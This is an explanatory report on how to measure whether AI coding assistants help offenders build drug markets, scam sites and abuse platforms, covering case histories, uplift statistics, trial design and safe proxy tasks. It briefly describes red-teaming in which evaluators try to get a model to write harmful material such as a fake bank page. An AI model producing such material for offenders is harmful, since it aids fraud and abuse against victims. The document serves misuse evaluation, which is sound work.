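# Measuring how much AI coding assistants help people build illicit websites

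## What illicit sites require and where coding fits in

AI coding assistants write software on request. Programmers use them for ordinary work, and people with no training use them to make small programs and websites. Some users will want a website for a crime, so AI companies, government institutes and academic researchers try to measure how much the assistants help offenders. They call this help uplift, the change in what a person can accomplish by adding AI to the tools they already have. To measure it, they need to know what offenders' websites do, how much of the work of running one is programming, and what offenders could already buy before AI could program.

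### Three kinds of site

An anonymous market is an online shop shared by many sellers, usually on the dark web, a part of the internet reached through software that hides people's identity and location. Incognito Market, a drug market, ran from October 2020 to March 2024. According to the US Justice Department's February 2026 press release *“Incognito Market” Owner Sentenced To 30 Years*, it had more than 1,800 sellers and 400,000 buyer accounts, and sold over $105 million of narcotics. Sellers paid an entry fee and then 5 per cent of every sale, which covered staff and servers. Buyers deposited cryptocurrency in the market's own "bank", and the software transferred the price of each purchase to the seller's account, so neither had to know who the other was. Rui-Siang Lin, who had led the market since about January 2022, closed it by stealing at least $1 million of those deposits and threatened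 to publish users' histories unless they paid.

Scam sites take money or personal data under a false identity. In early November 2025, someone registered a web address for a fake investment platform, which scammers at Tai Chang, a compound in Burma, used against Americans. About a month later, the Justice Department announced that it had seized the address, and by then the FBI had found several victims. The site showed them nonexistent profits and deposits that the scammers pretended to have added to their accounts. In such scams, a stranger typically makes contact through a dating app, social media or text message and builds a relationship before mentioning investments. Acting on FBI information about the compound, Meta removed more than 2,000 accounts from its social networks.

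Abuse platforms distribute sexual abuse material, mostly of children in the documented cases. *Organised crime online* (2025), by the EU police agency Europol, describes Kidflix, one of the largest. Its operators created it in 2021, and users paid in cryptocurrency to download or stream its 91,000 videos. It had about 1.8 million users, according to *Germany shuts down major child sexual abuse image platform* (Connor, 2025). By the time of Europol's report, police had identified 1,393 suspects and arrested 79.

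### The work of running a site

All of these operators needed a good deal more than software. A site needs a server whose owner will not shut it down. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), an assessment of online crime, describes hosting companies that systematically ignore complaints and legal requests, and criminal groups that have started to run their own servers instead. Operators also have to collect money from customers or victims, then withdraw it in a form they can spend without drawing the attention of banks and police.

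Illicit sites also have to attract visitors. Fraud groups buy advertising on the largest online platforms, and some have hundreds of people sending messages and making calls. The Justice Department's *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers* (April 2026) says that managers at Shunda, another compound in Burma, held trafficked workers and forced them to defraud victims under threat of violence and torture.

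Illicit sites also need trust, which scammers gain by deceiving each victim and markets have to earn from users who have good reason to withhold it. Europol says that "exit scams", in which administrators disappear with their users' funds as Lin did, are endemic. It also reports that criminal markets now close sooner on average, before they have time to attract large numbers of users.

The remaining task is surviving police action, and a seized website is fairly easy to replace. After US authorities seized the Tai Chang investment site, the scammers launched another that looked and worked much like it. The authorities seized that one too, along with 503 other fake investment sites. A market also needs sellers and buyers. In June 2025 police dismantled Archetyp, a drug market with more than 600,000 users, and two large rivals shut soon afterwards. A new market, BlackOps, opened in July and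 immediately listed 41,942 items. Europol takes this as a sign that users of the closed markets had moved there. If that is right, BlackOps needed working software, but it was large from the start because the closures had left many sellers and buyers without a market.

### How much of the work is code

Some illicit sites require hardly any coding. Riehle (2026) reports in *Operation Alice Exposes Fraudulent CSAM Platform* that one person operated more than 373,000 dark-web addresses over about five years. Over 90,000 of them advertised child abuse material in paid packages. TechRadar's *Global Europol crackdown knocks over 373,000 dark web sites offline* reports that some 10,000 people paid a total of around $400,000 and received nothing. That is a little more than one dollar per address. Because the operator delivered nothing, the software only had to show an offer and accept payment, and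 the operator can hardly have written each copy from scratch.

Incognito needed more complex software. It kept balances for hundreds of thousands of accounts and handled more than 640,000 transactions. Mistakes in this kind of code can lose money, and other criminals can exploit its weaknesses. The Justice Department attributes the market's growth to Lin's leadership and "sophisticated computer coding abilities". A market that holds its customers' money does need more careful programming than a page with a payment address on it, though prosecutors have some interest in overstating a defendant's skill. Kidflix probably falls between the two in difficulty, because streaming thousands of hours of video to a large audience is demanding, but lawful video services solved that problem long ago.

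Even where the code is hard to write, it may take up little of an operator's time. For *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (2021), Collier, Clayton and colleagues interviewed eleven people who ran or maintained services that knock other people's websites offline for a fee, and read forum and chat posts by others in similar trades. The interviewees spent most of their time on dull upkeep, dealing with complaints, server failures, and bans by hosting and payment companies. The sample is small, and these services are not one of the three kinds of site above, but markets and paid abuse platforms also have customers and servers, so their operators may face similar work.

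Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, go further and call coding a "fairly marginal" skill in the cybercrime economy compared with logistics, administration and business sense. They draw on earlier research and an archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They study that underground and leave out organised crime groups, so their judgement does not automatically apply to a compound like Tai Chang. It seems, if anything, more apt there, because if the number of fraud victims depends on how many people are at work talking to them, making websites faster will not raise it by much.

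Discussion of AI among fraudsters is also uneven. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments, dated up to January 2026, from nine communities on Dread, a dark-web forum. They sorted the communities into six stages of fraud: technical capability, acquiring stolen data, sharing techniques, forging identities, carrying out the fraud, and extracting the money. Of the 1,102 posts and comments that mentioned AI, 682 (62 per cent) came from the one community that represented technical capability. Three came from the stage of carrying out the fraud and five from extracting the money. AI came up in about 1 per cent of the technical community's content and about 0.05 per cent of the content at those two later stages, so the communities' different sizes do not explain the gap. However, the researchers counted words such as "ChatGPT",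 so their figures miss people who use a coding assistant every day but never mention it on Dread, and include people who only complain about one.

A coding assistant might matter less for building an illicit site than for writing the small programs that later answer customers or track payments. Collier and colleagues observed that operators generally did repetitive chores by hand because they lacked the skill to automate them, and Hughes and colleagues name the automation of such "boring" work as a key barrier to growth for many criminal businesses. A test that asks only for a website would miss any help with this automation.

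### From self-written tools to rented services

According to Hughes and colleagues, cybercrime in the 1980s and early 1990s was the work of a few skilled people who built their own tools. Larger communities formed in the 1990s, and newcomers started with programs that others had written and that they barely understood. People then began selling tools, but many of the tools were hard to use, so sellers ended up running help desks. When Zeus, a program that stole banking credentials, leaked to the public, anyone could get it for free. Many people still could not make it work, according to Collier and colleagues, and others earned money by setting it up for them. Eventually it became more profitable to keep the tool and rent out its use with support included, a model that researchers call cybercrime as a service. *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, a post on the security research blog Light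 Blue Touchpaper, says that this model let the skill barrier fall "to near zero".

LabHost, which a criminal network set up in 2021, shows how complete such a service could be. Its customers made phishing sites, which imitate a bank or a delivery company to collect passwords and card details. They could choose a ready-made site or order a custom one, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Law enforcement infiltrates fraud platform used by thousands of criminals worldwide*. Europol adds that the monthly subscription also included hosting and a tool that let unskilled criminals follow and control their attacks in real time. After police acted against LabHost in April 2024, investigators had linked 40,000 web addresses to it. In the rest of this report, "kits" means ready-made packages of this sort, whether code, templates or rented services. Judging how well they work requires separate evidence.

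### What AI coding products leave to the user

Coding assistants differ in how much work they leave to the user. With a chatbot, the user does most of it, asking for a piece of code, copying it into a file, running it, and coming back with the error message when it fails. Assistants inside a code editor save the user some of the copying, because the editor picks out relevant parts of the project and sends them to the model with the request. In both cases, the user has to know roughly which pieces make up a website and where each one goes.

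A coding agent takes over more of the work. Hughes and colleagues explain that developers train the model to issue commands, such as reading or writing a file, and surrounding software carries out each command and returns the result to the model. The agent can write a program, run it, find the fault and try again with little supervision. The user still has to say what the site should do, arrange hosting and payment, and judge whether the result is sound. People without training often skip that last step, describing what they want in everyday language and paying little attention to the code, a habit known as vibe coding. Hughes and colleagues note that this quickly produces something that runs but can leave increasingly obscure bugs behind. Such bugs matter far more on a market holding a million dollars of other people's deposits than on a scam page that will be gone in a month. An agent that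 tests its own work will catch some of the faults, but an untrained operator cannot tell how many are left.

An AI site builder also puts the site online, so a user who types a description gets a working website at a public address. That would suit a short-lived scam much better than an anonymous market, because the site runs on the servers of a lawful company, which can read its contents and shut it down. None of these products by itself supplies victims, sellers, a reputation or a safe way to spend the proceeds.

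### What evaluators have to find out

In red-teaming, evaluators play the part of a misuser and try to get harmful help from a model, such as a fake bank page. If the model complies, that shows it can write an illicit site, but not that it lets anyone do something they otherwise could not. Someone who would have rented a page from LabHost, and now has an AI write a similar one, may save the subscription fee but gains little or no new ability. Evaluators call this substitution. Someone who wanted a market with its own bank, and could neither program one nor find one to buy, might gain a lot.

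To tell these cases apart, an evaluator needs a baseline of what people achieve with other available resources but without the AI. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) criticize red-team reports for rarely including one. Red-team exercises typically end as soon as harmful content appears, so they don't show whether a user could have used that content, or what a motivated person could have done with a search engine instead.

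The most direct way to get both numbers is a randomised trial. Researchers recruit people, set them all the same task (in practice a harmless one that resembles the task of concern), and randomly assign half of them to use the AI and half to work without it. If people chose for themselves, those who picked the AI might be more motivated or better at programming, and would have done well regardless. Random assignment tends to even out such differences in a large enough group, so a clear gap in results between the two halves can be attributed to the AI. The researchers still have to decide what the half without AI may use. The AI may appear to help a would-be scammer a lot if that half has only a search engine and some tutorials, but may add nothing if it also has a kit.

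## How uplift is defined and calculated

Evaluators define uplift differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute uses the term for help to people attempting harm. OpenAI has used it for improvements from one model version to the next, with no people in the comparison. Evaluators who define uplift as the change AI makes to what a person can do, which can be zero or negative, still have to choose how to express that change as a number.

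### Three conditions and two ratios

Vaccaro and colleagues propose running the same task under three conditions. People attempt it without AI, but with search engines, documentation and whatever else is commonly available. The AI attempts it by itself. And people attempt it with the AI, through the kind of interface they would use in real life. If H stands for the performance of people without AI, and HAI for their performance with it, the uplift ratio is

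U = HAI / H

A ratio of 1 means that people do equally well with and without the AI, and a ratio of 5 means that they do five times as well with it.

The performance of the AI by itself does not appear in this formula. Vaccaro and colleagues measure it to find out whether people and AI achieve something together, or whether people merely pass on what the model produced. For this they define a synergy ratio,

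S = HAI / max(H, AI)

in which the denominator is whichever is better, the people or the AI. Suppose that 10 per cent of novices can build a test site without AI, that a coding agent left to itself succeeds in 40 per cent of attempts, and that 28 per cent of novices succeed with the agent's help. Then U is 2.8 and S is 0.7, so the novices are getting in the agent's way. An employer would find that disappointing. For a safety evaluator, a synergy ratio below 1 is hardly reassuring, because users who learn to interfere less could get closer to 40 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues accordingly want studies to vary how much training and practice people get with the model, and what extra tools surround it.

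Studies differ in what they let the comparison group use when measuring H. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such studies. Some studies gave the comparison group basic internet search, and others gave it human experts or alternative software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete long before they had AI assistants, so a measured gain is always relative to some earlier tool. The interviewees recommended naming that tool.

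One of them also described a "boiling frog" problem. As AI spreads into everyday software, the baseline rises, and each new product seems to add little to it. If the share of novices who can build a certain site rises from 10 to 20 to 30 to 40 per cent over three years, the year-on-year uplift ratio falls from 2 to 1.5 to 1.33, even though the share has quadrupled. Evaluators who want to measure AI's total effect have to keep an AI-free baseline, even after ordinary users have stopped working without AI.

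### Ratio or difference

The uplift difference is the success rate with AI minus the success rate without it, in percentage points. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it is easy to grasp and has no unit, so it can be used to compare tasks with different scoring systems. But a ratio can make a tiny change look large. If one AI product raises success from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, the ratio is 5, but only four more people in every thousand succeed. If another raises success from 50 to 90 per cent, the ratio is only 1.8, but 400 more people in every thousand succeed. Ranking the products by ratio would wrongly treat the first as the greater concern.

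Differences also tend not to carry over between groups with different starting success rates. A coding assistant that adds 10 points among students, half of whom could already do the task, will probably not add 10 points in a group where one person in a hundred could. Medical trials have the same problem. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, an extension of the CONSORT rules for reporting medical trials, notes that ratios are generally more stable across groups with different starting risks, but that a ratio alone can make an effect seem larger than it is when the outcome is rare. For outcomes that either happen or don't, both it and *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* ask for both the difference and the ratio, and uplift studies should report both too.

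The size of the ratio depends on whether it compares success rates or failure rates. When the success rate rises from 10 to 28 per cent, it increases 2.8-fold, while the failure rate falls by only a fifth, from 90 to 72 per cent.

If nobody succeeds without AI, H is zero and the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the AI has made an otherwise incapable person a viable threat, and say it calls for the highest level of scrutiny. That makes sense for one person whose abilities are known, but in a trial H is the success rate of a group, and a small group can easily score zero by chance. If none of 20 people succeed without AI and one of 20 succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite because of one person's success. Even if the true success rate without AI were 14 per cent, a group of 20 would have no successes about one time in twenty. Just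 one success without AI in a larger trial would make the ratio finite.

A group's ratio can also be unremarkable when AI has made many of its members newly capable. Each participant works either with AI or without it, so nobody can observe how the same person would have done in the other condition. But the two success rates show the minimum number of people who would succeed only with AI. If 10 per cent of a population would succeed without AI and 28 per cent with it, then at least 18 people in every hundred would fail without AI and succeed with it. The individual ratio for each of those people is infinite, while the group's ratio is only 2.8. Evaluators looking for newly capable people should therefore look at the difference between the two rates, even when the baseline is above zero.

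### Adding a kit

All of this leaves out the kit an offender could have used instead. Researchers can add the kit as a second factor by randomly assigning people to four groups: neither AI nor a kit, AI only, a kit only, or both. The site and the kit would have to be harmless imitations, consistent with Vaccaro and colleagues' advice to use safe proxy tasks. The table shows invented results for a trial with 100 novices in each group.

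| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift difference (95% interval) | Uplift ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No kit | 10% | 28% | 18 points (7 to 29) | 2.8 (1.4 to 5.5) |
| Kit | 60% | 66% | 6 points (−7 to 19) | 1.1 (0.9 to 1.4) |

A 95 per cent interval is, roughly, the range of true values that the data leave open. For a difference between two success rates p₁ and p₂, with n people in each group, it extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, and the standard error is

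√[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

For the novices without a kit this comes to 5.4 points, which gives an interval of about 7 to 29.

The AI clearly helps novices who have no kit. Among those who have one, it might raise success by as much as 19 points or lower it by 7. The kit clearly helps too, raising success by 50 points without any AI. The question behind substitution is whether having a kit changes how much the AI adds, which statisticians call an interaction. The AI adds 18 points without a kit and 6 with one, a gap of 12 points. The gap combines the uncertainty of all four groups, so its interval is wide, from about −5 to 29. Even after testing 400 people, the researchers could not rule out that the AI adds just as many points for people with a kit as for those without.

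If they compared ratios, they would reach a firmer conclusion. Dividing 2.8 by 1.1 gives about 2.5, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 5.1. The interval excludes 1, so the same 400 people do show an interaction on the ratio scale. The two answers are compatible because whether an interaction exists depends on the scale. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* gives a simple example. If a treatment moves one group from 5 to 10 and another from 15 to 20, the differences are equal, but the ratios are 2 and 1.33. Walter and Belo (2023) point out in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* that the absence of an interaction on one scale implies an interaction on a different one.

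But the result on the ratio scale follows almost automatically from the kit owners' baseline of 60 per cent. For the AI to multiply their success by 2.8 as well, 168 per cent of them would have to succeed, and the ratio cannot exceed 1.67 however good the AI is. Any kit that works well will lower the uplift ratio, whether or not people use AI as a replacement for it. If one counts failures instead, the interaction almost disappears, because the AI reduces them by 20 per cent without a kit and by 15 per cent with one. The difference in success rates seems the better scale for judging substitution, since it measures how many additional people succeed because of the AI, but the invented trial is inconclusive on that scale.

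Researchers could also miss how the kit changes AI's effect by averaging over it. Walter and Belo cite a review of 44 medical trials with this four-group design. In 82 per cent of them, the main purpose was efficiency, because every participant counts towards the estimate for both treatments. Only 18 per cent were designed mainly to study interactions. Here the average effect of AI is 12 points, with an interval of about 3 to 21, but this describes a population in which exactly half the people have a kit. If nine in ten had one, the expected gain would be about 7 points, and if nobody did, it would be 18.

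### How many participants a trial needs

The power of a trial is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. "Detecting" usually means getting a statistically significant result, one so far from zero that it would turn up less than 5 per cent of the time if the AI made no difference. For 95 per cent power, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = 13 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₂ − p₁)²

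The 13 is (1.96 + 1.645)², where 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent threshold and 1.645 from the 95 per cent power. To tell 10 per cent from 28 per cent, researchers need 13 × 0.2916 / 0.0324, or about 117 people per group. To tell 10 per cent from 15 per cent, they need about 1,130 per group, because the formula divides by the square of the gap. Walter and Belo use a somewhat more cautious formula, which would raise the 117 to about 130.

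*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives a rule of thumb that detecting an interaction takes about four times the sample needed for a main effect, and the invented trial fits it. To detect the interaction, a 12-point gap, with 95 per cent power, researchers would need about 680 people in each of the four groups, or about 2,700 in total. To detect the AI's average effect, which is also 12 points, they would need about 170 per group.

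Vaccaro and colleagues advise planning a trial to detect the smallest effect of safety concern with at least 95 per cent power, because they consider missing a dangerous product worse than raising a false alarm. That reasoning is sound, but their example of such an effect, a ratio of 5 or more, is much less convincing for websites. If 10 per cent of novices succeed without AI, a ratio of 5 means that half succeed with it, and a trial needs only 28 people per group to detect that difference. The same trial would miss a rise from 10 to 28 per cent more often than not. A ratio of 5 is also impossible when the baseline is above 20 per cent, and none of the ratios that Vaccaro and colleagues collected from earlier studies of biological misuse exceeds 2.5. A target in percentage points would avoid these problems.

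Researchers also disagree about how strict the significance threshold should be. The *Principles and Guidelines* recommend a threshold of 0.5 per cent for new claims about the effects of AI, because false positives in a young field set bad precedents. Vaccaro and colleagues keep the usual 5 per cent. They also warn that harsh corrections for testing many outcomes can hide real risks, and ask researchers to publish both corrected and uncorrected results. A large enough trial can guard against both false positives and missed risks. Keeping 95 per cent power at the stricter threshold takes about 50 per cent more people, which raises the number per group from 117 to 178, or from roughly 1,130 to 1,720 for a small effect. Few evaluators could afford a trial large enough to detect a small effect at that threshold, and they would do better to report the confidence interval so that readers can see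 how much uncertainty remains.

All of these calculations start from a guess about the success rates, which can be badly wrong. Before their laboratory trial with 153 novices, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, assumed that 18.8 per cent would complete the main tasks without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent, so a trial that had seemed large enough when it was planned had too few successes to support strong conclusions about the main outcome. Building a website is easier to try out in advance than laboratory work, and a pilot study would reveal with little effort whether a task was hopelessly hard or trivially easy.

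### When the result is not significant

The 6-point effect among kit owners in the invented trial is not statistically significant, but this does not show that the AI gives them no uplift. In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (2026), Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner call inferring no effect from a non-significant result one of the most widespread misreadings in science. Such a result can mean that there is no effect worth caring about, but it can equally mean that there is one and the trial was too small or the data too variable to reveal it.

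An equivalence test can tell these cases apart. Before the trial, the researchers state the smallest effect that would matter in either direction, which sets an upper and a lower limit. Afterwards they test two hypotheses, that the true effect lies above the upper limit and that it lies below the lower one. If they can reject both, they conclude that any remaining effect is too small to matter. In practice they check whether the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely within the limits, using 90 per cent because each of the two tests allows a 5 per cent chance of error. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend such tests whenever a study finds no significant uplift. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) is a standard introduction and includes a spreadsheet for the calculations.

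Suppose evaluators had decided in advance that any uplift under 10 points was negligible. The 90 per cent interval for kit owners runs from about −5 to 17 points, which includes both zero and values above that limit, so the trial shows neither that the AI helps them nor that its help is negligible. Even if the AI truly added nothing, researchers would need about 620 people in each group for a 95 per cent chance of showing that the uplift is below 10 points. If it added 6 points, they would need about 3,100 in each group, because the true uplift would be only 4 points below the limit. Showing that a product is harmless can therefore take a far larger trial than showing that it is dangerous. A developer who runs a small study and reports "no significant uplift" has not shown that the product is either harmless or dangerous.

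The result then depends on the limit. Tomek and colleagues say there is no universal rule for choosing one, though some fields have conventions. In pharmacology, for instance, two versions of a drug count as equivalent if the 90 per cent interval for the ratio between them lies between 0.80 and 1.25. AI evaluators have no comparable convention, and a careless choice can make the test worthless. The 90 per cent interval for the ratio among novices without a kit is about 1.6 to 4.9. With a limit of 5, the AI would therefore count as no concern, even though it nearly tripled the number of these novices able to build the site.

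Setting the limit after seeing the results would be even worse, so evaluators need to register it beforehand. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes keep a secure register, where independent reviewers could check a plan without making a sensitive protocol public.

### Judging uplift against a preset threshold

A company deciding whether to release a model needs a yes-or-no answer, and an interval does not provide one. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) sets out a rule for reaching that answer. The paper covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but its statistical method does not depend on the subject. In the study, 527 non-experts wrote plans, and experts graded them without knowing whether the writer had used a model. One group used the model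 from the start, another used only ordinary internet search, and a third wrote a plan without the model on one day and revised it with the model on another. This design let the researchers estimate separately how much the model adds to a plan written from scratch and to an existing plan.

Under the researchers' rule, uplift is "material" if the improvement on any graded measure is both statistically significant and at least a tenth of the measure's range. Significance is tested at 5 per cent after a Bonferroni correction, which divides that threshold by the number of comparisons. Both requirements must hold for new plans and for revised ones.

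Such a rule requires an effect of meaningful size, and nobody can change the threshold afterwards, but it is cruder than it looks. On a success rate, which runs from 0 to 100 per cent, a tenth of the range is 10 points. In the invented trial, the AI's uplift of 18 points for novices without a kit would pass easily. However, the interval around that estimate reaches down to 7 points, so passing shows that the uplift is above zero and that the best estimate is above 10, but not that the true uplift is above 10. The researchers would need about 590 people per group to have a 95 per cent chance of showing that. Failing the rule does not show that a model is safe, for the same reason that a non-significant result does not.

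Requiring success on both new and revised plans is also risky. Someone who uses AI to improve a kit is doing something like revising an existing plan, and there the AI in the example adds only 6 points, an estimate that is itself uncertain. Evaluators who applied the joint requirement to websites would report no material uplift, even though the AI nearly tripled success among people who had no kit. Gupta and colleagues found that in at least one of their four weapon categories, the model's effects on new and revised plans went in opposite directions. They take this as a reason to measure the two separately, and it is an equally good reason to judge separately whether each shows material uplift.

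Their framework also sets thresholds for performance itself, which an uplift ratio does not measure. One threshold is met if experts rate at least 10 per cent of the model-assisted plans as containing expert-quality instruction. All four categories met it, but only one showed material uplift, so the quality of the model's output was a poor guide to how much it helped. Another threshold compares the plans' estimated chance of success with the success rate of real attempts. An evaluator of coding assistants could similarly assess whether the finished site would work well enough to be useful to an offender.

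The threshold rule gives a verdict but no probability. Hong and colleagues calculate probabilities with a Bayesian model, which combines prior assumptions with the data to give a probability for every possible effect size. Their main comparison was not significant, but pooling all five laboratory tasks gave a 78 per cent probability that AI raised success on the core tasks by any amount. An evaluator can also use the model to calculate the probability that an effect exceeds a chosen threshold. In the invented trial, assuming no strong prior expectation either way, the probability that the AI adds more than 10 points is about 93 per cent for novices without a kit and about 28 per cent for those with one. The probability that it adds more without a kit than with one is about 92 per cent. That is below the usual standard of proof, but a company deciding on a release may not want to wait for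 a trial with 2,700 participants.

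## Choosing safe tasks that stand in for the real ones

To measure uplift for scam sites directly, researchers would have to ask people to defraud someone. Testing a live drug market would require drugs, and testing an abuse platform would require material that is illegal to possess. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore tell researchers to use proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that participants attempt in place of the harmful one. The participants are substitutes too, because nobody can recruit real offenders for such a trial. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, a later version of their interview study, that researchers recruit students or professionals, whose motives and constraints differ from those of offenders.

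As of December 2026, no published trial appears to have had people build an illicit market, a scam site or an abuse platform, or a task explicitly chosen to stand in for one. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of AI help with harmful tasks. Eight concern biological, chemical or similar weapons, and the ninth is a cybersecurity challenge. Unpublished work may exist. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with their interviewees, and the teams behind three of them did not expect to publish, for commercial or security reasons.

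### What a proxy has to preserve

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) offers practical advice on choosing proxy tasks. The researchers asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Half had ChatGPT and the internet, and half had only the internet. The pilot was too small to measure uplift, but it led the researchers to five requirements. In order of importance, a proxy task should be safe, resolving, representative, segmented and objective.

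A task is safe if no likely mistake by a participant can cause harm, so a website trial would need a closed network, invented companies and dummy money. It is representative if it fits an explicit threat model, which describes the offender's skills, aims and resources. In a segmented task, people can attempt the later parts even after failing an earlier one. For example, researchers might give everyone a working login system at the halfway point and still learn who can build the payment system. Objective outcomes depend as little as possible on an observer's opinion.

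A resolving task is one that few or no people can complete without AI, which leaves room for AI to improve the results. The Los Alamos task fell short of this because three of the five people without AI had finished it after two attempts, compared with four of the five with AI, though experts had helped those who got stuck. The researchers suggest making such tasks harder with tight time limits or mislabelled supplies. This would be a mistake for websites, because if many beginners can put up a simple scam page with a tutorial, low uplift is the correct result. A researcher who replaces that task with a harder one will find more uplift partly because they chose the task to show it. The proxy should be about as hard to build as the site it represents, regardless of how that affects the measured uplift.

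### Measuring how close a proxy is

To make the choice less a matter of opinion, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest scoring every task on features such as complexity, programming knowledge, the tools and coordination it requires, and how easily others could detect it. Their example uses 18 features. If v and u are the scores of two tasks, and w is the weight of each feature, a standard measure of similarity is

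S = Σ w v u / √( Σ w v² × Σ w u² )

which equals 1 for tasks with identical scores. Vaccaro and colleagues print a different denominator, with which a task would not generally score 1 even against itself, so they probably intended something like this one.

The paper illustrates the method with invented scores for two tasks, a harmless laboratory protocol and a plan to acquire biological materials that could be misused. It reports a similarity of 0.78, but the standard formula with equal weights gives 0.90. The tasks score this high even though the harmless one gets 0.9 for detectability and 0.2 for potential scale of harm, while the other gets 0.3 and 0.8. Tasks that share many ordinary features get a high similarity score even if they differ on the few features that make one of them dangerous. A second-hand bookshop and a drug market would probably score as similar for the same reason.

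Vaccaro and colleagues then convert the similarity into a probability that the proxy is valid, which comes to 88 per cent in their example. They chose the formula's values for illustration, and those values give even a proxy with zero similarity a 68 per cent chance of being valid. Researchers would need real data before using any of these numbers.

The more useful part of the proposal is that a proxy should have to predict results on other, similar tasks. The suggested standard is an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, where

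R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the measured uplift on each task, ŷ is the uplift researchers predict from the proxy, and ȳ is the average across tasks. "Out-of-sample" means they test the prediction on tasks they did not use to make it.

That standard is low. Suppose uplift varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Guessing the average every time would typically be wrong by 10 points, and using a proxy that just met the standard would reduce this to 8.7. An appendix to the paper sets an even lower standard, a correlation of 0.25 between uplift on proxies and uplift on their targets, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.06 and a typical error of 9.7 points. Correlation also doesn't detect consistent exaggeration, since proxies that showed double the real uplift on every task would still correlate perfectly with their targets.

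Even a low standard takes many participants to check. Each task gives only one uplift figure, and distinguishing a 10 per cent success rate from a 28 per cent one takes about 117 people in each of two groups. Twenty such tasks would need nearly 4,700 participants, unless the same people attempted several.

The appendix also calls for measuring uplift on the harmful target itself, which researchers cannot do. They can test predictions among lawful tasks, such as whether uplift on a small shop predicts uplift on a booking service or a ticket exchange. Extending the results to a drug market remains a judgement, and a large step, because all the lawful tasks lack the same things, including the need to hide and the threat of police action. A proxy could predict uplift on every lawful task well and still be wrong about the drug market. One interviewee suggested to Paskov and colleagues that researchers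 ask subject experts about a proxy's quality before the study, and register what they expect the results to imply. This would make it harder to call the proxy unrepresentative only after an unwelcome result, though it would not validate the proxy.

### Lawful equivalents for three kinds of site

The table gives one possible stand-in for each kind of site, for use in a closed test environment. These are illustrations, not tasks from existing trials.

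| Illicit site | Lawful stand-in | Work it covers | Work it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous market | A shop where several invented sellers offer second-hand books, with dummy payments | Accounts, balances, orders, disputes | Hiding the operators, finding tolerant hosting, attracting sellers, earning trust, cashing out, surviving police action |
| Fake investment site | A classroom trading game with play money | Convincing pages, accounts, displays of gains and losses | Finding and deceiving victims, receiving their money, replacing a seized site |
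| Abuse platform | A members' library of nature films with dummy subscriptions | Uploading, searching, streaming to many users, paid access | Obtaining the material, secrecy, hosting, collecting real payments, surviving police action |

*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) shows that such an environment is practical, though it tested AI models working without people. Each model had up to five hours to build each application from a written description, in an isolated environment with test versions of payment and email services. In early 2026, the best model overall passed 71 per cent of the checks on applications that needed neither service and 30 per cent on those that needed both. Only seven of the 50 test applications needed both, and newer models will do better. Still, the gap suggests that a market proxy without payments would exaggerate how much AI helps.

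Researchers could lawfully add some of the missing work. Volunteers could play customers with complaints, or the researchers could shut down the server halfway through and time how long participants take to restore the site on another, which is part of what scammers do after a seizure. Deceiving victims and laundering money are much harder to imitate harmlessly, and a trial that leaves them out measures uplift only for the software. Such a trial also covers only one route to the crime, and one interviewee warned Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on the route studied does not rule it out on others.

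### What counts as success

At Los Alamos, one participant in each group completed every step and still produced no detectable protein. A website can fail in the same way, with every page in place and an order button that does nothing, so someone has to try it out. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *WebGen-Bench*, automated this for 101 website requests, 22 of which involve online sales. They wrote 647 tests, each with an action and an expected result. An AI agent opens the finished site in a browser, attempts the action and answers yes, no or partial. The researchers estimate that a person would need almost 11 hours to run all the tests. *WebGrader* (2026), a paper on training models to build websites, gives the formula for the score:

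functional success rate = (number of yes + 0.5 × number of partial) / 647

A site can score well on an average like this and still be useless. A market that passes nine of its ten tests scores 90 per cent, but if the tenth is payment, nobody can buy anything. Of the applications built by the five best models that Tran and colleagues tested, only 8.8 per cent earned a perfect score, and 12.8 per cent scored zero. Researchers running an uplift trial should name the essential functions in advance and count a site as a success only if all of them work. The average can then show how far the unsuccessful participants got.

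Automatic scorers also make mistakes. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) point out in *WebCraftBench* that programs that only read the code can give credit for functions no user can reach. Agents that use a browser may overlook working functions or blame the site for their own errors. When Tran and colleagues compared scorers, their human reviewers agreed with one another on 89 to 94 per cent of steps. The AI model that Tran's team chose as the benchmark's scorer agreed with the reviewers on 86 per cent on average, but another model did so on only 36 per cent.

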